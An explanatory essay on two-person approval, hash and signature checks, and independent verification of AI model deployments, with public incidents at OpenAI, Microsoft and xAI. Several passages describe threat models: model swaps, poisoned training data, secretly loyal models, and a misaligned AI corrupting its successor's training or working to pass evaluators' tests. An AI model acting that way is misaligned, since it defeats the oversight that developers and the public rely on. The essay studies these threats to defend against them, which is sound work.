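# Joint approval and independent checking of AI model deployments inside frontier labs

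## What a lab approves and what it runs

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models and deploy them for customers and their own staff. Joint approval requires two or more people to agree before a model goes into use. Independent checking lets someone who didn't install the model confirm that the running model is the one the approvers agreed to. A company needs both because its engineers still copy, convert and configure a model after it is approved, and any of that work can change how the model behaves.

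Security specialists treat this as a question of integrity. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and distinguish it from confidentiality, which is protection from theft or disclosure. They think confidentiality has received more attention. The research organisation RAND has published a threat model and a set of defences against model theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering.

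### The parts of a deployed model

Most of what people call "the model" is one very large file of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A training run produces many saved versions of this file, called checkpoints. An authorised checkpoint is one the company has approved for use.

Engineers rarely run that file by itself. They may load add-on weights, a much smaller file that adjusts the model for one task or one customer. They may also run a compressed version, which stores each number less precisely to save memory but gives slightly different answers. The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Safety filters, often smaller models, read the requests and answers and block some of them. The serving system, the hardware and software that load the weights and produce the answers, has its own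 settings, such as how long the model may reason before it replies.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, counts prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents that a model can search while it answers) as part of the "AI system" along with the weights, because they strongly influence what the system can do. So when an approver agrees to "the model", it is worth knowing whether that means only the weights or the whole system.

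### One model from training to service

A hypothetical lab trains a model called Tern, which has 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, so its file is about one terabyte. The training run saves a checkpoint every few hours, and the staff choose number 412 as the final one.

A model can be compromised before the lab approves it. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data, text planted so that the model learns some hidden behaviour, as the main route for deliberate tampering. If someone had poisoned Tern's training data, checkpoint 412 would carry the fault, the evaluators might miss it, and the lab would then approve and run the same bad file. Comparing the running model with the approved one would not reveal the fault, because the comparison only detects changes made after approval.

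Evaluation comes next. Thorough tests take days or weeks, and training may continue in the meantime, so the evaluators could easily have run their longest tests on checkpoint 395 and only a quick set on 412. That mismatch would be accidental, but someone who wanted Tern to pass could also give them a tamer variant on purpose. Either way, the results apply to the version they tested, with the system prompt and filters in place at the time.

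Two directors now read the results and agree that Tern may go into use. If the approval form gives only the name "Tern", it covers any file that anyone later calls Tern. Identifying checkpoint 412 by its contents would limit the approval to that one file.

Engineers then copy the file to several data centres. They might pick up the wrong checkpoint, or a transfer might damage the file. Banerjee and Aarne describe a deliberate version, the model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with it. They worry less about crude damage, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because developers record how well each checkpoint performs and would notice a sudden drop. A swapped-in model that performs well would presumably cause no such drop. They propose computing a checksum of the weights, a short fingerprint of the file,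 and signing checkpoints at each stage of development.

Conversion is harder to check. To save memory, the engineers compress Tern from 16 bits per weight to 8, which halves the file, and they compile it separately for each type of chip. These changes are legitimate, but the new file's fingerprint no longer matches checkpoint 412's. The lab can trace the new file to the checkpoint only if it records the conversion and fingerprints the result too. Conversion is also a convenient time to slip in an alteration, because everybody expects the file to change.

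Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that conversion can also go wrong by accident. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and tunes the software for each. On Google's chips, some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so parts of the system that should have agreed on the most likely next word sometimes disagreed, and that word was dropped from consideration. Engineers patched the symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the patch, which exposed a second fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

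The last stage is serving, where a model's behaviour can change even if its file is correct. In August 2025 Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

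A second episode followed in March and April 2026, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays, a deliberate choice that it later reversed.
- On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour.
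- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in this line, but a broader set of evaluations later turned up a 3% drop on one test.

Anthropic reported that the layer that runs the model was unaffected throughout, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were also unaffected. A check on the weights alone would therefore have passed every day of the episode. The reasoning bug also passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing.

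Both accounts come from the company itself and concern the quality of answers, and nobody has suggested sabotage. But they show that a served model can behave for weeks in ways its makers didn't intend while they look for the cause. Somebody who wanted to alter Tern at this stage might only need to edit the prompt or disable a filter, without changing the weights.

### Internal and external deployment

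Customers raised the alarm in both episodes. External deployment means making a model available to customers, partners or the public, so many people can notice when something is wrong. Internal deployment means making a model available for work by the company's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal deployment produces no user reports, press coverage or outside research unless the company chooses to disclose something.

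Definitions of internal deployment vary. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, reserve the term for systems available only inside the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a lab and are also sold to the public. They count any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The first definition is awkward for approvals because a model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day of its public release, even if staff kept using it exactly as before.

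Internal use tends to differ from external use in ways that matter for approval. Staff may get earlier versions of a model. Stix and colleagues note that a company can deploy a system internally at any stage of its safety work, including before it has added safeguards. Internal versions may also have weaker filters. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. The model may also have much broader access within the company, including permission to read private code, write experimental code and start training runs. In some cases staff can rewrite the system prompt.

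It is hard to say how common this is. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence about the permissions internal systems had, and much of their account describes what could happen. They also thought some companies may let staff fine-tune (train a little further for a purpose) their own variants, which are then hard to track. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how their internal models relate to the released ones, whether as the same model, a fine-tuned variant or a smaller model trained to imitate it.

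Suppose that for a month before the directors met, the lab's researchers had been using Tern's checkpoint 380 without filters and with write access to the lab's code. The approval of checkpoint 412 does not cover that use. If the lab's rule applies only to public release, nobody had to approve checkpoint 380.

### Release, access and change

Companies use the word "approval" for several decisions, and a company can have a strict rule for one and a lax rule for another.

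Release approval is the decision that a model may go into internal or external use. The directors gave this approval for Tern. Access approval is permission for a person to reach the weights or the production systems, usually for a limited time. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* largely recommends access controls for the weights of deployed models, namely encryption, storage on secure servers and role-based permissions. None of these measures requires two people to agree on which model is deployed.

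Change approval is permission to alter something already in use, such as code, a system prompt or a serving configuration. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised tighter change controls for Claude Code. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change, and it built tools to make these changes easier to review and audit. It also added waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. Anthropic did not specify in its post how many people must approve a change.

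Suppose Tern's lab requires two directors to approve a release and one manager to approve access to the weights, but assigns nobody to approve edits to the prompt. The lab can truthfully say that it has multi-party authorisation, a rule that an action needs approval from at least two people, but a single engineer can still change how Tern behaves by editing the prompt. A company's claim to require joint approval therefore means little unless we know which of these decisions it covers.

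### The two-person rule

Multi-party authorisation with exactly two people is called two-party control, and its best-known form comes from nuclear weapons. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the US Air Force aims to prevent anyone acting alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, or doing anything to them without permission. American missile silos enforce this through hardware as well as regulations, since a launch requires turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

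The detailed requirements are stricter than the phrase "two people" suggests. A 2013 US Air Force instruction required each member of the pair to hold a certification of personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". If one person alone in a restricted zone had the chance to tamper, the unit had to report a violation, whether or not any tampering had happened. The instruction made an exception for emergencies that immediately threatened people's safety or the weapon's security, but war-plan exercises did not count as emergencies, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that instruction and kept the two-person concept.

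The requirement to detect an incorrect act is the hardest to carry over to AI. Someone with the right training can see a colleague make a mistake while working on a warhead. Tern's second director sees only a form and a summary of test results, so her signature gives no protection if the model file is the wrong one.

In banking, a different person does the later check. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, describes larger institutions that split a wire transfer among an initiator, an approver and a reconciler. The reconciler compares what went out with what should have gone out according to the records. Tern's lab has an initiator and an approver but no reconciler.

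### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A reconciler for AI models would need some way to recognise a file of a terabyte, and there are standard tools for this.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. If the directors had written the hash of checkpoint 412 on their form, anyone with access to a copy of the checkpoint could recompute the hash and compare it with the one on the form.

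A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key vouched for a particular file. If each director signs the hash with their own key, engineers can set up the serving system to refuse any file that doesn't have both signatures.

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a hardware component about which software and data a machine has loaded. This evidence is useful because a correct file on disk does not prove that the machine is running that file.

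### Three meanings of "independent"

Someone still has to review the results. Companies and their critics both often call this reviewer "independent", which can mean a second colleague, a separate team or an outside body.

A second colleague is enough to catch a mistake or stop one person from acting alone. That colleague may well sit at the next desk, work to the same launch date and report to the same manager.

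A separate team has its own manager and isn't responsible for delivering the launch. Stix and colleagues propose two such bodies within each company, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies. Separation from the launch helps, but everyone involved still works under the same chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls and may influence internal reviews, so a separate team protects least against those leaders.

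An outside body does not answer to the company's management, but it sees only what the company lets it see. Charnock and colleagues give recent examples of such access. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the British and American government AI institutes access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them. All of these outsiders tested how well a safeguard held up. Confirming that a server has loaded the weights the company approved is a separate task that would need a different kind of access.

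## The proposal for joint approval, weight checks and logs

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to carry out that task for the models they deploy. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers it in a few sentences under the heading "Deployment controls". They propose that several people should have to authorise a new model before it goes into production, and that someone independent should verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. The company should also keep logs of who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave.

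Banerjee and Aarne recommend these measures but do not claim that any company follows them. They do not say how many people must approve or whom the verifier must be independent of. It is also unclear whether "production" means only the service that customers use or includes models that only staff use.

Banerjee had been more specific in an October 2025 post, *Secretly loyal AIs*, which dealt with the main model that a company's own staff rely on. He wanted independent teams to review and approve a model before it takes on that role, an audit trail that nobody can alter, and regular audits of past deployments, including external ones. On that reading, the proposal covers internal deployment, but a company that adopted just the later wording could apply it only to public releases.

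### What each part stops

Suppose Tern's lab adopts only the approval rule. One person can no longer deploy a model on their own authority. But if an engineer copies the wrong checkpoint to the data centre, by accident or on purpose, the two directors have no way to find out.

If the lab adopts only the weight check, it compares the file on each server with a list of authorised checkpoints and catches the substitution. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to repeat this comparison periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, which should also catch a swap made in the third month of service. But if one manager can add a checkpoint to the list, the servers will run whatever she adds and the check will still pass.

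Logs help a lab work out what went wrong after the fact, though they don't block anything at the time. Suppose users complain in May that Tern's answers have become short and careless. The signatures show that two directors approved the model, and the hash shows that the right file is running. An investigator still can't see whether anyone tested for this problem or whether the lab wanted shorter answers. One of the three causes of the Claude Code complaints was a deliberate choice by Anthropic. With a written statement of the intended behaviour, someone outside the team can tell whether a change was deliberate or a fault.

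Logs may also deter tampering. In a follow-up essay from May 2026, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee writes that the goal is to make tampering hard enough, and the consequences of getting caught severe enough, that a rational person wouldn't attempt it. Tampering need not be impossible. If investigators can trace a change to a particular researcher, the company can dismiss that researcher and other labs can refuse to hire them. Banerjee concedes that deterrence works less well against states. It also works only if the culprit cannot edit the log, and Banerjee and Aarne ask for tamper-proof logging.

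Even with all three parts in place, a single engineer could still edit Tern's system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that someone could swap the prompt as well as the model. Elsewhere in the report, they propose a remedy: voluntary federal standards that would let users confirm which model version and system prompt they are dealing with.

### Who might tamper with a model

Of the four kinds of attacker they consider, Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely, because states have large budgets, skilled teams and a record of similar operations against nuclear and industrial systems. The main restraint on a state is the risk of being identified, which would harm its diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely. Insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak, but they face prosecution. The two groups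 overlap, since intelligence services recruit insiders.

The third kind is misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Such a system might interfere with its successor's training to pass on its goals. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably can't do this, but that models may be able to soon. The last kind is terrorist groups, which are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because they can manage only crude attacks on public data. Ordinary criminals aren't on the list because corrupting a model pays much less than stealing it or holding a company to ransom.

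Joint approval requires a second person to agree, which obstructs an insider or a state that works through an insider or a stolen account. It does not help against a terrorist group that plants text on the public internet, because the damage occurs before there is a model checkpoint to approve.

An AI agent with an engineer's permissions would face the same obstacle as an engineer, as long as people still give the approvals. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) find that chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and similar senior staff still make the important go/no-go decisions. They also expect that companies may soon let AI agents authorise deployments, and warn that in the extreme case an agent could approve the internal use of other agents with insufficient safeguards. A rule that requires "multiple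 parties" would then have to specify whether an AI agent can be one of them.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a state's intelligence service. The paper proposes that developers report most details of their insider defences confidentially to regulators, because a malicious employee could exploit published details. That seems sensible, but the public would mostly have to trust the regulator's judgement of those defences.

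### Executives and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because a chief executive can present a request for unusual access to the weights as a business need, while an engineer would have to justify it to somebody. Executives also have the power to override security controls and sway internal reviews. A sudden jump in AI capability, they add, could expose executives to unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert the systems they run. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. None of those cases involved AI, so they support the general point about executives more than the specific one about models. Banerjee and Aarne also see a risk from junior staff, because engineers who work directly on training have hands-on access and fewer people watch what they do.

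The particular worry is that an executive might give a model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

The closest thing to a public example comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about its own origins. That may well be true, but a widely used model was still deferring to one person's opinions, and its users hadn't been told.

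The fullest version of the argument about executives is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper argues that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model currently takes a lot of technical work, so someone would probably notice. Once AI systems do most AI research, an executive could assign the work to them, with few people watching. That model would then help to build the next one and could pass the loyalty on.

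Several generations later, a government or army might buy one of the descendants. The buyer would test it carefully, but the company's own models would have been compromised for some time by then and could put considerable effort into passing the tests. Forethought ranks the leaders of AI projects as a greater risk than officials or foreign adversaries.

If this is right, the first compromised model might never be released outside the lab, and an approval rule that begins at public release would start too late.

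Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this depends on AI much more capable than anything then available. AI has since come closer to that level. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own estimate that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although people still set the higher-level directions. Banerjee adds in his follow-up essay that senior executives will be among the last people AI replaces. They would therefore keep their access longer than most colleagues who might have objected.

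### How much a second approver adds

A second signature helps only to the extent that the second person might catch what the first one missed. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this benefit can shrink.

Let p be the probability that an approver misses a bad change. Let c be the probability that the second approver merely follows the first. Both miss the change if the first approver misses it (probability p) and then one of two things happens. Either the second follows along (probability c), or she looks for herself (probability 1 − c) and misses it too (probability p). So the probability that both miss it is

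p[c + (1 − c)p].

When p = 0.1, a single approver misses the change 10% of the time. If the second approver always looks for herself, c is 0 and both miss it 1% of the time. If she follows the first approver three times in ten, both miss it 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 3.7%, of the time. That is still better than a single approver, but nearly four times the 1% that a two-approver rule would suggest.

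The formula assumes that the first approver is honest. If he wants the bad change to go through, he will approve it, and only the second approver can stop it. The chance that it passes is then c + (1 − c)p.

| How often the second approver follows the first | Both miss an honest mistake | A bad change passes when the first approver wants it to |
|---|---|---|
| Never (c = 0) | 1% | 10% |
| 3 times in 10 (c = 0.3) | 3.7% | 37% |
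| 6 times in 10 (c = 0.6) | 6.4% | 64% |
| Always (c = 1) | 10% | 100% |

Adding a third approver only partly makes up for copying. If the third follows the first 30% of the time, independently of what the second does, all three miss an honest mistake 1.4% of the time. Two people who always check for themselves miss fewer. Copying also removes much of the benefit of having good reviewers. If each approver misses only one bad change in a hundred, two independent approvers miss one in ten thousand, but they miss about thirty times as many if the second copies the first 30% of the time (c = 0.3).

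These values of p and c are illustrative, and Banerjee and Aarne give no measured ones. The formula also leaves out a common way for two careful people to make the same mistake. If both directors rely on the same summary of Tern's test results and it omits the problem, both will miss it even though neither copied the other.

### Habit, cost and collusion

Banerjee and Aarne do not discuss approval by habit, a serious omission given how much depends on c. Pistillo and colleagues give reasons to think such approval is a real problem. They argue that the volume and speed of AI-generated work force reviewers to either rubber-stamp it or hand the review to more AI agents. They infer from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read roughly 50 of them.

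Tern's directors might well take more care over a release decision than over a flagged transcript, because release decisions are much rarer. But Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents now summarise, filter and analyse evaluation results, so the directors could each spend a day on a document that a single model wrote. If the lab replaced both directors with copies of one AI model, c would presumably be close to 1.

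The proposed logs would record who approved Tern and what testing took place, but not whether a director read the material before signing. To expose the habit of signing without reading, the lab would also have to record what each approver examined.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this friction prevents companies from adopting them. They call for research into versions that slow developers down less. They do not estimate the delay from any particular measure, so it is hard to judge how much research would be enough.

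The burden of approving releases is probably modest, because a lab launches new models fairly seldom. But Banerjee and Aarne also want multi-party authorisation for changes to training datasets and to the algorithms that filter them. Those changes are presumably far more frequent, so most of the burden would come from them.

Automation also makes every human step look slower by comparison. Suppose Tern's lab takes 60 days to produce a new version, and approval takes two of them, or about 3% of the time. If AI agents cut the other 58 days to six, approval takes up a quarter of the time, and someone will propose getting rid of it. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies into handing over the remaining human decisions. They quote Anthropic's figure that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. Forethought concludes from the same problem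 that a leader will find it harder to justify removing a control that barely slows anyone down.

Banerjee and Aarne have no answer to the problem of collusion. Banerjee's earlier demand for sign-off from independent teams helps a little, since a dishonest approver would need an ally in another team. Forethought similarly recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of the work. Both measures increase the number of people who would have to collude, but neither rules collusion out. The weight check would not catch colluding approvers, because they would authorise the bad checkpoint through the proper process and the servers would run exactly what the form specified, though the lab would have a record of who signed.

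### When the boss overrides the rule

Banerjee and Aarne say more about the problem of executive override than about how to address it. Their deployment controls don't specify who may overrule a refusal, or who else must be told. They recommend stronger insider threat programmes, but such programmes normally answer to the management they would have to investigate. Their proposed standards follow RAND's security levels, the first of which mentions disgruntled employees, but none of the levels mentions executives. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* goes further and recommends "zero-trust governance" for access to the training pipeline, "including for executives". Under zero trust, a system verifies each person every time they request access, whatever their rank. But at most companies, whoever runs that system ultimately reports to the chief executive.

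Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons for building them anyway. The leader couldn't remove some safeguards alone, because they are written into a government contract or are part of an outside body's powers. Others have supporters who would resist their removal. And many people who might abuse their position are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but wouldn't dismantle a working system to create one.

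This reasoning seems right, and it affects how a lab should write its approval rule. If Tern's chief executive can drop the second signature by sending an email, the rule protects the lab from everyone except her. If a customer's contract requires the signature, or an independent board member receives a copy of the log each day, she may still get her way, but it will be much harder to do so quietly. A provision of this kind would considerably strengthen Banerjee and Aarne's proposal.

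### A correct copy of a corrupted model

The weight check cannot detect tampering that happened before approval, so it doesn't protect against the poisoning of training data, the attack that worries Banerjee and Aarne most. They know this, and present the check as one of several layers of defense.

Forethought recommends taking a fingerprint of the model immediately after training and saving it in several safe places. Unlike a fingerprint taken at approval, this would also protect the weeks of testing in between. Tern's evaluators could confirm that they had tested checkpoint 412 and not a better-behaved version. But the fingerprint would still not cover anything that happened before the end of training.

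During training, auditors have no fixed copy to compare the weights with, since the weights change at every update. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing a snapshot at each step, perhaps with the data and settings that produced it, but admit that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. One copy of Tern's weights takes up a terabyte, so a run of 100,000 updates would fill 100 petabytes before the lab had saved anything else. Labs could also make training exactly repeatable, so that auditors could rerun it and see whether they got the same model. Training today is not repeatable in this way, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research.

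Conversation logs might reveal an insider's activity earlier than hashes can. In his follow-up essay, Banerjee argues that an insider would most likely rely on automated AI researchers and would have to instruct them in something close to plain language. A company that kept and monitored its employees' conversations with its internal models would therefore have a good chance of spotting the instructions. The logs in the deployment proposal are different, because they would start only when somebody asked for approval.

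If a model is already corrupt, Banerjee and Aarne rely on their other layers. Developers would audit the training data, test every checkpoint, and examine the model's weights as well as its behaviour. They would then monitor and restrict the deployed model in case it is compromised. Banerjee and Aarne say all of these methods are significantly underdeveloped. Tests of behaviour alone look especially weak, because they mostly failed to find a planted loyalty in the experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), where monitoring the training data did better.

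Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work. A single attacker is unlikely to have corrupted all of them in the same way, so the uncorrupted models should flag a corrupted one. This depends on several companies being at a similar level, but he thinks one will more likely than not pull ahead. He is also not confident that frontier companies are putting the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place.

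## Approvals that were bypassed or failed at OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI

Frontier companies already have approval rules, and some failures of those rules have become public. Someone can bypass an approval by putting a model or prompt into use without the required agreement. The right people can also follow the process and approve something they should have refused. A lock on the serving system may prevent a bypass, but it won't stop a bad model that the right people have approved.

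The evidence for these failures is uneven. xAI and OpenAI published accounts of their own mistakes. Most of what is known about the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft comes from former insiders, some of whom testified in a lawsuit between business rivals.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, set up the Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. On paper, this was an unusually strong form of joint approval because it involved two companies. As described, though, the board's review applied only to public releases, so it did not cover models that only staff used.

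By November 2022 Microsoft was apparently testing a chatbot on users in India. Fortune (2023) found a 23 November post on Microsoft's support forum from a user who said that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but they resembled what users of Microsoft's new Bing search engine saw the following February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Semafor criticised the company for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

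People disagree about which model Sydney ran on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the rollout from reports of Bing's strange behavior, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from expanding it.

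Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this in June 2024, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the new Bing, which it launched that February. That doesn't settle whether the November tests used GPT-4, since a precursor to the new Bing could have run on a different model.

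Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, contradicted Shaw's denial when she testified in court in May 2026. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that she was a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but the precedent concerned her because she wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful.

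In a third version, which comes from the dispute between OpenAI's directors and its chief executive, Sam Altman, he failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Several accounts from OpenAI's side agree about the test, and one of the witnesses was under oath. But these witnesses worked at OpenAI, while Microsoft ran the test, and they may all have heard about it from the same few colleagues. The allegation is probably true, but the accounts don't prove it.

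If the servers had recorded the hash of the weights they loaded, and the board had recorded the hashes it approved (including those of any converted copies), someone could have compared the two lists in 2022 and found out that day which model the company was running, without needing a trial.

The India test needed a release approval for external deployment. The rule already required the board's agreement, and Microsoft allegedly went ahead without it, so requiring a second signature would have added nothing. The two companies might have prevented the test by configuring the servers to refuse any OpenAI model that lacked the board's digital signature. Microsoft ran the service, so it could presumably have removed this block, but it would have had to do so deliberately and couldn't then have called the test a misunderstanding.

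Two weaknesses would have remained. First, "public release" is a poor trigger for a review, because a company can argue that a small, unannounced test isn't a release. Requiring review before any outside user gets access would leave less room for that argument. Second, if Kokotajlo is right that the board let the rollout continue after it learned of the test, then the board imposed no consequence for a breach it knew about.

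### What the safety board had cleared

OpenAI's board of directors was separate from the Deployment Safety Board, the company's joint committee with Microsoft, and depended on others to learn what the committee had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

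Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem in recorded testimony played at the 2026 trial. She said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She said this was incorrect. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's second-hand account of India because she gave it under oath and, as a senior executive, dealt with Altman directly. It is still one person's recollection of a conversation, given in a hostile setting. Musk, who owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati now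 runs her own AI company. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the directors removed him in November 2023, so she doesn't seem to have a simple grudge.

OpenAI's public replies have mostly not addressed what the safety board approved. In 2024 its spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". At the trial, its lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Altman may be right about Musk's motives, but they have no bearing on the board's approvals.

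If Toner's and Murati's accounts are accurate, both relied on Altman's word for what others had decided, and he was the executive with the most authority to press for a launch. A second signature would have helped only if they could see it. The directors could have looked for the committee's digital signature on each of the three enhancements and found it on only one. Murati could have asked for an exemption signed by the lawyers. Such checks take almost no effort, and they work against a chief executive as well as an engineer, provided the chief executive doesn't hold the committee's key.

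Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified about a milder failure. She said the directors "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with them. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't a neutral witness either. Her complaint was that nobody informed the directors, not that OpenAI bypassed a required approval. A company's rule should specify both who must approve a release and who must be told beforehand.

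### The changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI's two incidents in 2025 were failures of change approval, and both involved its chatbot Grok.

In February, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, Fortune (2025) reported. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained.

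By Babuschkin's account, one employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone. Some readers will doubt that the idea came from a junior employee, because Musk owned the company and the line protected him from criticism. Outsiders could see the text of the prompt, but they have only xAI's account of who wrote it and why.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Grok began raising theories about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompts. It reversed the modification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

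In code review, one engineer normally proposes a change and a colleague reads and approves it before it takes effect. So by its own account, xAI had a form of two-party control over prompts by May, and one person still bypassed it. xAI did not identify the person or explain the method, so it is hard to say what would have stopped them. If the person edited the live prompt directly, xAI needed servers that accept only prompts signed by two people. If an administrator used an emergency override, such servers would help only if the override also required a second person.

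A second signature is more useful for a system prompt than for a file of weights, because a reviewer can read a prompt in a few minutes, while the director who approves Tern cannot read 500 billion numbers. Almost any colleague who saw the February line in xAI's prompt would have asked why it was there. Such a reviewer comes close to meeting the Air Force's standard, which requires the second person to be able to recognise an incorrect act. Some harmful edits look innocent, as Anthropic found with its cap on the length of replies, but neither of xAI's changes seems to have been subtle.

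### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to monitor Grok's answers more closely.

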